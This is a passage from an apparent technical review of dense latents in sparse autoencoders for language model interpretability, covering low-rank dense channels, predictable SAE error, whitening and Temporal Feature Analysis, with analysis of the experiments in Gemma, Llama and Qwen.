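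Allowing negative coefficients solves the smaller of these problems by reducing 2*r* latents to *r*, but about *r* still have to be active. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the *k* coefficients with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so that one latent can represent both ends of an axis such as positive and negative sentiment. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signed codes reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but, in contrast to earlier work, increased it on real language and vision activations. Signed codes also made the learned dictionaries more stable between training runs.

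Dense features do not always form antipodal pairs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse model with 30 million features that predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of reconstructing activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, mostly related to tokenisation or grammar, but no antipodal pairs. Even the two features with the most clearly opposite meanings, one for words unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This fits the idea that pairs come from reconstruction, because a transcoder does not need to reconstruct both ends of an axis. The study also shows that dense features can remain in a dictionary large enough to split them up.

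### Six classes of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sort dense latents into six classes, using an automated test for each.

| Class | Quantity tested | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | above 75% |
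| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length that lies in ten directions with little effect on the next token | above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted, or 100 most suppressed, tokens that begin with the same character | at least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's word class predicts whether the latent fires (AUC) | above 0.75 |
| PCA | Cosine with the first principal component | above 0.75 |

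The position latents are the most direct evidence for a low-rank component. Sun and colleagues projected the activations of 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto each latent's dictionary direction. Latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, and those that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, so it seems to respond to real paragraph boundaries.

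Song and Zhong's averages would miss much of this structure. Sentences start at different places in different texts, so a signal for position within a sentence mostly cancels out in an average over texts and ends up in the remainder. The remainder may therefore contain further low-rank structure.

Nullspace latents are another good candidate because they align with a subspace that is fixed in advance. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. The ten weakest singular directions of this matrix have little direct effect on the scores, although they account for a large part of the activations' norm. In layer 25, 0.4% of latents pass the test for alignment with these directions. Three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

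The model appears to use these directions to control its confidence. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the activation by its overall size, so a larger component in the ignored directions shrinks the rest of the vector. This brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one latent pair, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected from this mechanism. However, other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. The cut-off is also lenient, since a latent with 0.2 of its length in the ten directions has only 4% of its squared length there, although that is about ten times what chance would give.

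The meaningful-word latents occur mostly in early layers and distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". Many of them reach an AUC of about 0.8 on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts labelled by word class. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token on which the latent fires ranks above one on which it does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distinction needs only one direction for the whole corpus, so it counts as low-rank, but its value changes from word to word, so a low-rank component does not have to change slowly.

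The alphabet latents look more like ordinary sparse features with unusually broad meanings. They promote or suppress candidate next tokens according to their first letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, of which 21 are dense. The dense ones listed in the paper are active on 11% to 16% of tokens, while narrower versions, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", are active on fewer than 1%. At a typical frequency of 14%, about three of the 21 dense latents are active per token on average. A low-rank description would need up to 21 coefficients on every token, so the sparse code is shorter.

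An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reports that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The fuller analysis by Sun and colleagues confirms this only for the first principal component. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of that component, and the alignment persists across dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Little of the other dense latents' length lies in even the top five components. This is compatible with a low-rank component, but it suggests that a truncated SVD, which keeps the top principal components, would often choose the wrong directions for it. The slow directions from the previous section also overlapped little with the top components.

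The six classes cover less than half of all dense latents, so the number of classes is weak evidence about the dimension of the dense subspace. Comparing layers provides broader evidence because it does not require interpreting the latents. Sun and colleagues computed the angles between different layers' subspaces of latents that are active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the subspace changes again in the last few layers. For randomly chosen non-dense latents, the typical angle was close to 90° for every pair of layers. A persistent component of the residual stream would produce this pattern.

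### The steering test for context-binding latents

In the middle layers, some dense latents are active over long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register that tracks which of a text's main ideas is currently active, without a fixed meaning of its own.

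They tested whether the pairs affect what the model writes:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases in it on which each latent of the pair was active.
2. Let the model continue the text, and ask another language model whether the continuation is more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. Remove both latents' directions from the activation, add one of them back at twice the strength it had earlier in the text, and generate and judge a new continuation.
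4. Among the cases where the judgement flips, count how many flip towards the added latent.

If steering had no effect, about half of the flips should go in the intended direction. For two of the best pairs, the shares were 81.5% and 76.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain shares this high, because Sun and colleagues included only pairs with at least 40 flips, and even with 40 flips, a share of 75% is about three standard errors above half. The directions therefore influence the content of the continuation.

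It is much less clear that the latents' meaning depends on the text. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given phrases from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given phrases from other texts. A register with changing contents would produce this difference, but so might a latent with one abstract meaning. For example, if a latent always marked the specific example within a general discussion, phrases about casinos would still be a poor guide to a continuation about healthcare. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general property of this kind. One could test for it by giving the judge a written description of the proposed property instead of example phrases and checking whether fewer cases are unclear.

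On either reading, a register is low-rank over the whole corpus because, unlike the document vectors in the previous section, it uses the same direction in every document. This holds even if what the direction represents is specific to each text. Context-binding latents may also overlap with the slow directions that the pilot study found in layer 12 of the same model, which would be easy to check by computing the cosines between the two sets.

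### Linearly predictable SAE error

Dense latents can only reveal dense structure that is strong enough that representing it lowers the loss. Suppose that each active latent adds λ to the loss and that a token has the coefficient *a* on an isolated direction of unit length. Activating a latent for this direction reduces the squared error by $a^2$, so it lowers the loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$. With λ = 1, a direction with coefficients of ±2 on every token gets a pair of dense latents, but one with coefficients of ±0.5 gets none and adds 0.25 to the squared error of every token. Forty such directions would add 10, so an SAE could leave a substantial dense component in its error even if it has dense latents.

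Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used about 247,000 activations and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. Write $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ for the error on token *t*. They looked for the matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the original activation,

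$$\min_B \sum_t \|Bx_t - e_t\|^2,$$

and tested it on activations that they had not used for fitting. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. A linear prediction of the error's squared norm did even better, at 70% to 95%.

The matrix does more than correct for the reconstructions being about 10% shorter than the original activations. If it only rescaled them, its predictions would be almost parallel to the activations, but the cosine similarity is about 0.5. When Engels and colleagues added the predictable part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered by about as much as expected from the size of that part.

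Omitted dense directions and sparse features that the dictionary has not learned can both make the error linearly predictable. A dense direction *v* contributes $vv^\top x$ to the error. If a sparse feature's direction *y* is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, $yy^\top x$ recovers its contribution exactly, whether it appears on every token or on one in a million. Forty omitted dense directions would need a prediction matrix *B* of rank 40, while 2,000 omitted rare features could need one of rank 2,000. Engels and colleagues did not limit the rank of *B* or report what rank the prediction needs. Their finding that half of the error is linearly predictable is therefore compatible with a low-rank dense component but does not show that one exists.

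Much of the predictable error probably consists of unlearned sparse features. At a fixed sparsity, its share falls as the dictionary grows, while the unpredictable error in the middle layers stays roughly constant. Additional latents should help with rare features but do little for a dense component, which is limited by how many latents can be active at once. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, also attribute much of the linear error to features that a general-purpose SAE lacks the capacity to learn. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text alone and explained up to 20% more variance. This result supports their explanation, although a narrow domain may also have its own dense directions, which an SAE trained only on that domain could fit better.

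Two results are consistent with SAEs leaving a dense remainder. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated SAE error to ever larger dictionaries, the total levelled off above the unpredictable part, so some linearly predictable error should persist at any dictionary size. They also trained a new SAE on the predictable error of one Gemma 2 9B SAE. It left 54% of the variance unexplained, only slightly better than the 59% for the unpredictable error. That is surprisingly poor if the predictable error is a simple sum of sparse features, though a long tail of very rare features could also explain it.

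Engels and colleagues interpret their results with a model whose "dense" term is, by definition, something that no low-dimensional subspace can contain, such as noise. This term therefore corresponds more closely to the residual *E* than to the low-rank part *L*.

Refitting *B* with its rank limited to 10, 50, 200 and so on could settle much of this. If a few dozen directions gave most of the predictive power, the SAEs would be missing a low-rank component. If the prediction kept improving up to a rank of several hundred or more, unlearned features would be the better explanation. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense channel beside the SAE, which could represent such a component without using any active latents.

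## A rank-24 linear channel beside a sparse autoencoder

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues trained the kind of dense channel that Engels and colleagues suggested, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They argue that the residual stream contains a "computational scaffold", a low-rank component that the model depends on but that sparse codes represent badly. They think this component is a major source of dense latents.

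### The architecture

The model is *X* = *L* + *ZD* + *E* with both parts learned together. For one token, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = BAx + zD + b.$$

The matrix *A* compresses the 2,304 numbers of the activation to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them again, with no nonlinearity in between. The other terms make up an ordinary SAE. With *r* = 24, *A* and *B* have about 111,000 parameters, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million. Deng and colleagues tried BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, so its first few thousand latents are also trained to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

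The simplest loss for such a model is the usual squared error of $\hat{x}$, with the sparsity rule applied to *z* alone. Without the SAE, the best channel under this loss would project onto the top *r* principal components. With the SAE, the channel is most useful for directions that a sparse code represents inefficiently, such as those along which nearly every token varies. These are often the top principal components, but not necessarily.

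This loss cannot be used to choose *r*, because each additional direction lowers it. At *r* = 2,304 the channel could copy the activation and leave nothing for the SAE to reconstruct. One could instead raise *r* until few dense latents remain, or count the channel's coefficients toward the sparsity limit. An SAE with *k* = 64 would then be compared with one that has *k* = 40 and a rank-24 channel.

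### Fewer dense latents and better probing

The rank-24 channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. This agrees with the experiment in which Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace of the dense latents and retrained, but the channel keeps the information in the reconstruction. The reduction is partly due to dense activity moving from the latents to the channel. With an 84% reduction, an SAE with 100 dense latents would keep 16, and the channel would add 24 coefficients that are active on every token.

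Scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation also improved for both types of SAE at matched sparsity, and these improvements are harder to explain away. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on only one or a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents associated with one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

If "matched sparsity" counts only latents, it leaves out the channel's 24 coefficients. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much one uncounted coefficient can matter. They routed a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), around the SAE and added it back afterwards. On Gemma 2 2B, when they lowered *k* from 64 to 63 to offset the extra coefficient, about two thirds of the improvement in reconstruction remained. The correction for 24 coefficients could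 be considerably larger.

### Removing the component

Deng and colleagues also removed the component from the model's activations and compared the damage with that from two other removals. They report the damage as a multiple of the original cross-entropy. The last column converts it to nats, assuming an original cross-entropy of 3.0, the value Delisle and Tan measured for this model on Wikipedia text.

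| Removed | Cross-entropy multiplied by | In nats, from 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned 24-dimensional component | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component | 2.9 | 8.7 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of 12.5 nats. Removing the learned component multiplies the loss by 7.5, which makes the model worse than uniform guessing unless its original loss was below 1.7 nats. Missing information alone would not normally do this, since a model that has no information about the text can still predict from how common each token is. A loss of 22.5 nats means that the model puts very low probability on the correct tokens. The model clearly needs the component to work normally, but the factor of 7.5 is a poor measure of how much information the component holds.

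Some of the damage could come from normalisation, because later layers divide their input by its size. On a token where the removed directions hold 99% of the squared length, everything else reaches the next layer ten times larger than before. Such inputs don't occur in the model's training or ordinary use.

Delisle and Tan show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with either the average over all tokens or the average at that token's position, and measured the cross-entropy.

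| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

The average at a position is the same for every text, so the second replacement removes any information PC1 carries about a particular text. Losing that information barely harms Gemma and Llama, which depend on the usual pattern across positions, especially the very large value on the first token. Such massive activations occur in a few coordinates on a few tokens, and later attention heads attend heavily to those tokens. In Qwen, a third of the damage remains, perhaps because its massive activations are not confined to fixed positions.

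The same test on all 24 directions would show how much of the factor of 7.5 comes from text-specific information. One could also replace the component with values from other texts at the same position, or remove it and then restore each activation's original length.

Massive activations also make it unclear whether the component is dense. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Such a direction is low-rank but large on only one token per text, so it resembles the outlying rows that Outlier Pursuit separates more than a background shared by all tokens. Deng and colleagues identify their component with the top principal components and outlier dimensions, so some of the 24 directions may also be large on only a few tokens. Refitting the channel without the first few tokens of each text would help distinguish these directions from those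 shared by all tokens.

### Two nearly identical subspaces

Deng and colleagues describe the learned subspace as geometrically near-identical to the span of the top 24 principal components, yet removing the learned subspace does far more damage. This could happen in several ways.

An average measure of overlap can hide a single different direction. If two 24-dimensional subspaces share 23 directions and the last ones are perpendicular, the average squared cosine between them is 23/24, or about 0.96. The model may be very sensitive to the one direction that differs. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes at the first layer affect the final residual stream. The effective rank of this map is only 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 in a Gemma model with 42 layers, so a few directions have most of the effect. The effective rank is probably higher from layer 12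 onwards, because fewer layers remain. But Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, found that sensitivity is also concentrated in a few directions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They stress that the variance along a direction is not directly related to its effect on later layers, so PCA can miss an influential direction.

A small angle can also matter when the component is huge. Suppose a token's activation has a component of 1,000 along one direction, and the rest of the activation has length 50. Removing a direction tilted 5° from the first leaves a remnant of the large component with length 87. This remnant is larger than the rest of the activation and points mostly in a new direction. Sensitivity to small changes would not predict the effect of such an edit.

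The remaining possibilities concern how the channel is removed. PCA describes variation around the average activation. If the channel also represents the average, removing the channel shifts every token's activation by the same vector, which removing the principal components may not do. Subtracting the channel's output *BAx* also differs from projecting out the subspace the channel writes to. Training does not force *BA* to be a projection, so the channel could write 1.3 times the true component while sparse latents cancel the excess. Subtracting the channel's output would then leave −0.3 times the component instead of zero.

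To decide between these explanations, one could project out both subspaces in the same way, treating the average identically, and then remove only the directions in which they differ most. If one or two directions account for most of the gap, the "scaffold" consists mainly of those directions, and the rank of 24 is a poor measure of its size.

### Sparse latents that carry the same component

Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly, because removing the 787 latents does much less damage than removing the component. But removing these latents does slightly more damage than removing the top 24 principal components. The case for redundancy therefore depends on the factor of 7.5, which is the number most likely to reflect unfamiliar inputs.

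Removing a latent also removes the part of it outside the subspace. When Delisle and Tan removed 585 latents that were unusually well aligned with PC1 in Gemma 2 2B, cross-entropy rose by 0.98 nats. It rose by 0.19 nats when they removed only the latents' parts along PC1, and by 0.78 when they removed only the parts outside PC1. If the 787 latents behave similarly, much of their effect does not come from the shared component.

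Delisle and Tan also prove that a signal along one direction *v* has infinitely many exact sparse codes. For example, two latents can point 80° away from *v* on opposite sides. With a coefficient of 2.9 each, they rebuild a component of size 1 along *v*, and their parts perpendicular to *v* cancel. Removing one latent leaves a squared error of 8.3, while removing both leaves an error of 1. The error from removing latents is therefore a poor measure of how much of a component they carry.

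This non-uniqueness supports the view that a TopK dictionary is poorly suited to such a component, but the problem may be fixable without a channel. The coefficients of the two latents in the example add up to 5.8, while a single latent along *v* needs a coefficient of only 1, so a penalty on coefficient size favours the simpler code. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important latents that also appeared in a second training run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Part of what looks "inherently unsuitable" for sparse coding may therefore be a weakness of the TopK rule. However, the penalty does not reduce the number of active latents that a 24-dimensional component needs.

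### Topic classification

The evidence that the component is meaningful comes from MMLU questions. A classifier identified a question's topic with 98.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance when the component was removed. Removing 2,048 topic-aligned sparse latents had almost no effect.

How surprising this is depends on whether Deng and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal. A classifier trained on intact activations may fail because it relied on the missing directions, or because the removal shifted its inputs, even if the other 2,280 dimensions still contain topic information. If a retrained classifier also performed at chance, the result would be remarkable, because nearly all linearly available topic information would lie in 24 directions. PC1, at least, does not hold such information. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on Gemma 2 2B's activations with and without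 PC1, and the average accuracy across four text classification tasks was 86.04% both times.

The retrained version would also create a problem for the proposed division of labour between the channel and the dictionary. The channel passes on everything in its subspace, including the part of each sparse feature that lies there. For a feature in a random direction, that part is only 1% of its squared length. But if topics lie almost entirely within the 24 directions, the channel carries them instead of the dictionary. Topics look like content that sparse latents could have represented in a form people can name.

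The result also covers only a fixed list of school subjects, which can need far fewer directions than the document vectors of a whole corpus.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

The channel's 24 coefficients have no individual meaning under the reconstruction loss. For any invertible 24 × 24 matrix *R*,

$$BAx = (BR^{-1})(RA)x,$$

so one can mix the coefficients in any way without changing the output. Rotations are only a special case. It is therefore pointless to label the coefficients one by one as people do with SAE latents.

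A researcher can choose coordinates by some other rule, such as variance, slowness or effect on the output, but that rule needs its own justification. A researcher can also study the subspace as a whole by testing what it predicts. Delisle and Tan did this for PC1. In Gemma 2 2B, it explains 19% of the variance of log position and 15% of the surprisal of the next token, but only 2% of the entropy of the prediction and less than 1% of token frequency. A direction that mainly marks the first token would produce roughly this pattern.

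A dense channel therefore moves much of the interpretation problem into the channel itself. This can still be useful, because 24 dimensions are easier to study than a hundred dense latents scattered through a dictionary, and the remaining latents may become clearer. But a description of the model that lists only the active latents would omit the channel, the part whose removal does the most damage.

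The channel easily reproduces the strongest directions, so the error outside its subspace is more informative than the total error. When a few directions hold most of the variance, reproducing them well can hide large errors elsewhere. In Delisle and Tan's Gemma 2 2B activations, for example, PC1 holds 78% of the variance. Their SAE leaves only 4.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 20.8% of the variance outside PC1.

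### Removing or rescaling directions before training

Simpler methods address the same imbalance without learning a channel. Delisle and Tan's bypass computes PC1 in advance, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds PC1 back. Its benefits depend strongly on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, the error outside PC1 fell by 34%, and the loss added by inserting the SAE fell by 44%. In Gemma 2 2B, they fell by 1.2% and 4.7%, and sparse probing changed by only 0.3 percentage points. Scores for automatically written explanations of the most important latents fell slightly.

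These Gemma results come from layer 13, one layer after the site Deng and colleagues used. They suggest that the gains from the rank-24 channel do not come mainly from the strongest direction. A natural next step would be to compare the learned channel with a fixed bypass of the top 24 principal components. If the bypass performed as well, joint training would be unnecessary.

Whitening keeps every direction but gives all of them the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compute the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ = *EΛE*ᵀ, and transform each activation to

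$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu).$$

The columns of *E* are the principal components, the diagonal entries of Λ are their variances, and μ is the average activation. Whitening moves the four tokens from the first section, (5, 3), (3, 5) and their negatives, from the corners of a long thin rectangle to the corners of a square. The SAE works in the whitened space, and the inverse transformation restores the original scale before the loss is computed.

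Sarawatula and Klindt tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M. For TopK SAEs, the accuracy of probes that use one latent rose from 75.4% to 80.9%, while explained variance fell from 83.7% to 79.4%. Their scores on targeted probe perturbation did not improve significantly. SAEs with an L1 penalty improved almost fivefold on that metric but still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs.

Whitening thus improves sparse probing without separating out any component. Some of the gain from the rank-24 channel could likewise come from preventing a few strong directions from dominating the dictionary's training. The improvement in targeted probe perturbation is better evidence for the channel, since whitening did not clearly improve it for TopK SAEs. A direct comparison should be easy, because *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained both BatchTopK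 and Matryoshka SAEs on whitened activations from the same layer.

Unlike a channel, whitening amplifies weak directions, some of which may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest this as a reason for the worse reconstruction. On Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% and the bypass reduced it by 38%, but whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

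Noroozi and colleagues choose directions by their effect on later layers rather than by their variance. They keep the 1,536 most influential of Gemma's 2,304 directions and discard the rest before training. Probes on these reduced activations did better than probes on the full ones. But the reduction helped only slightly when combined with an SAE that learns its own version of whitening, and only when the probes could use very few latents. This approach leaves the most influential directions in the sparse dictionary, whereas Deng and colleagues handle a component they consider highly influential outside it. Measuring the overlap between the 24 learned directions and the strongest of the 1,536 would show how far the two methods disagree.

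Other methods change what the dictionary has to represent. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts the part of the activations that an earlier layer linearly predicts and trains the dictionary on the remainder. On Gemma 2 9B, this explained less of the variance but preserved more of the model's predictive performance. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives each feature its own small subspace. Low rank is then a property of individual features, which can still activate on few tokens, rather than of a component shared by all tokens.

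### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) use low rank for a different purpose. They leave a trained SAE unchanged and fine-tune the language model to work with it. Each adapted weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *UV*, where *U* and *V* are thin matrices, so the change to the weights has low rank. Training minimises the difference, measured by KL divergence, between the output probability distributions of the original model and the adapted model with the SAE's reconstruction inserted.

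Adapting the model to the SAE with low-rank weight changes closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap that the SAE had caused, and it reached a given loss faster than training an SAE on the model's output from the start. The method can also adapt a model to several SAEs at once. Only the weight changes have to be low-rank, so the method's success does not show that activations contain a low-rank component. An explanation based on the adapted model also may not hold for the original one, even if their outputs are similar.

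The result suggests that some of the damage from an imperfect reconstruction occurs because the later layers were not trained on it, since the SAE itself passes on no more information than before. One could test the scaffold with the same technique by removing the 24 directions, training a small low-rank adapter on the later layers, and measuring the cross-entropy again. If the cross-entropy returned close to its original value, the factor of 7.5 would mostly be due to unfamiliar inputs. If it stayed high, there would be much better evidence that the directions hold information the model cannot get elsewhere.

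## Temporal Feature Analysis and the predictable part of a token's activation

The rank-24 channel uses the same directions for every text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), an alternative that adapts to each text. TFA splits each token's activation into a predictable component, built from the activations of earlier tokens, and a novel component, which is represented by an ordinary sparse code. The conference version of the paper calls the method "Temporal SAE", which is also the name of a different method.

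### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues first measured how activations depend on position, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. To estimate the intrinsic dimension at position *t*, they take the activation at that position in *M* different texts, scale each one to unit length, and average the squared cosine over all pairs. The estimate is the reciprocal of this average:

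$$\hat{d}(t) = \left(\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos^2\!\big(x_t^{(i)}, x_t^{(j)}\big)\right)^{-1}.$$

If the activations spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/*k* and the estimate is *k*. For the four-token matrix from the first section, the estimate is 1.17, which is below its effective rank of 1.65 because this measure gives more weight to the strongest directions.

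On web text, the estimate rises steadily with position, within a range of about 90 to 120 for Gemma and 300 to 500 for Llama. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each text as a control, so that every position contained the same mixture of early and late tokens, the estimate stayed nearly flat. The trend is more trustworthy than the values themselves, because an appendix to the conference version of *Priors in Time* plots values of 10 or less for the same layer of Gemma on the same collection, perhaps because only one of the two analyses subtracted the average activation first.

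Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per token. But the measure compares different texts, so it could also rise because the texts differ more in subject by the 500th token. In the first section's example, four tokens each use a single dictionary entry but together span four dimensions. The intrinsic dimension could likewise grow without each token needing more latents. A more direct test would count how many latents an SAE needs at each position to reach a fixed error.

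The second measurement is autocorrelation, the cosine between a token's activation and those of tokens a short distance before it. For the same distance, the cosine differs noticeably between early and late positions, so the activations are non-stationary. The surrogate replaces every cosine with the average for its distance, so it does not vary with position and serves more as a visual reference than as a test.

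The third measurement is how much of an activation its context can explain. Lubana and colleagues subtract the average activation at the token's position and project the result onto the subspace spanned by the preceding tokens' activations. For comparison, they use random directions and the first token instead of a stationary surrogate. A context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance. The curves fitted in the conference version of *Priors in Time* are slightly lower, at 71% and 76% for the two models.

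A random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space explains 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance on average. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, it explains 12%. The measured figure is far higher, but a random subspace is a weak baseline because activations concentrate in certain directions whatever the text. If 70% of the variance were spread evenly over 50 directions and the rest over the other 2,254, the intrinsic dimension would be about 100, similar to Gemma's. 500 tokens drawn from unrelated texts would then explain about 73% of the variance, because they would cover the 50 strong directions almost completely.

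Most of the 80% could therefore reflect directions that all texts share. Replacing the preceding tokens with the same number of tokens from another document would show how much the actual context adds. This matters for TFA because a fixed channel could handle the shared directions without using the context.

### The independence prior

The main theoretical argument in *Priors in Time* starts from the loss that an SAE minimises over a text:

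$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(z_t).$$

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the exponential of its negative, which turns the sums into products:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}.$$

In Bayesian terms, the first product is the likelihood of the activations given the codes, and the second is a prior over the codes. The prior has one identical factor per token, so it treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution. One token's code therefore gives no information about the next token's code, and the number of active latents has the same distribution at position 5 as at position 500.

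Suppose a latent for legal language is active on ten consecutive tokens of a contract, and another latent is active on ten tokens scattered across ten texts. If *S* counts active latents, both add 10λ to the loss. A prior suited to text would penalize the first pattern less, because if one token is part of a legal passage, the next probably is too.

With BatchTopK, the tokens in a batch share one limit on the number of active latents, so their codes are not strictly independent. Lubana and colleagues restore independence by replacing this limit with a separate penalty for each token. The order of the tokens does not affect the loss in either case.

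A prior determines the choice between codes only when they fit the data about equally well. So although the independence prior means that training does not reward persistence, an SAE can still learn latents that stay active for long stretches if the activations contain something that lasts. Sun and colleagues found such latents in Gemma, in the context-binding pairs described earlier.

### Too few latents for the local dimension

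A second result concerns the sparsity budget. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface that is *m*-dimensional near some point. A fixed set of *K* latents can reproduce movement in at most *K* independent directions. If *K* is smaller than *m*, an SAE can keep its error low around that point only by switching latents as the activation moves, so nearby activations get different active latents.

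Suppose activations of equal length lie in a plane, a dictionary has one direction every 10°, and each code can use only one latent. An activation at 44° uses the latent at 40°, and an activation at 46° uses the latent at 50°. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes share no latent and have a cosine similarity of 0, so the codes alone don't show that the activations are almost the same. Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides what seems to be one feature among several latents.

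The result requires an error that is small compared with the neighbourhood, because one fixed set of latents is always nearly good enough within a very small neighbourhood. Real SAEs leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, so they can ignore some directions of movement instead of switching latents. It is also unclear whether *K* is smaller than *m* in practice. The intrinsic dimension of 90 to 120 describes how activations from different texts spread out, and the dimension of the surface around a single activation could be much lower. The conference version omits the proposition.

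### The method step by step

TFA uses one dictionary *D* for both components. For the token at position *t*, it does the following:

1. Convert the activation of every token up to *t* into a non-negative code, by taking its dot products with the dictionary directions and setting negative values to zero.
2. Compare the current token's code with the earlier ones, using a learned attention layer. The result is a set of non-negative weights that sum to one.
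3. Combine the earlier codes, after a learned linear map, with these weights. This gives the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, and the predictable component is $z_{p,t}D$.
4. Subtract the predictable component from the activation and encode the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder. This gives the novel code $z_{n,t}$.
5. Add the two codes and decode them, so that $\hat{x}_t = (z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})D$.

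Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{x}_t$ and applies the sparsity rule only to the novel code. The independence prior therefore still applies to the novel code, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this is also an assumption.

For example, suppose there are no learned maps, the three earlier activations are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (0, 5), and the current one is (4, 2). Attention could give the first two a weight of one half each and the third a weight of zero. The predictable component is then (4, 0) and the novel component is (0, 2). If the current activation were (0, 6) instead, attention could put all its weight on the third token, making the predictable component (0, 5) and the novel component (0, 1).

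The example also shows that "predictable" has a weak meaning here. The predictable component is the part of the activation that TFA can assemble from earlier tokens, using weights that depend partly on the current activation. It is therefore not a forecast made before the token arrives. A surprising return to a topic from 300 tokens earlier would count as predictable.

The loss does not determine how much of the activation the predictable and novel codes should each carry. Lubana and colleagues report that the two codes compete during training. The novel code dominated at first, because reconstruction is easier to learn than prediction, and the predictable code dominated later. In some runs the novel code then suddenly became dominant again, and the predictable code became useless. This reversal was rare for Gemma but frequent for Llama until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At layer 26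 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable code never became dominant. They suggest that late layers discard context that the next token does not need, in which case an ordinary SAE may suit those layers well.

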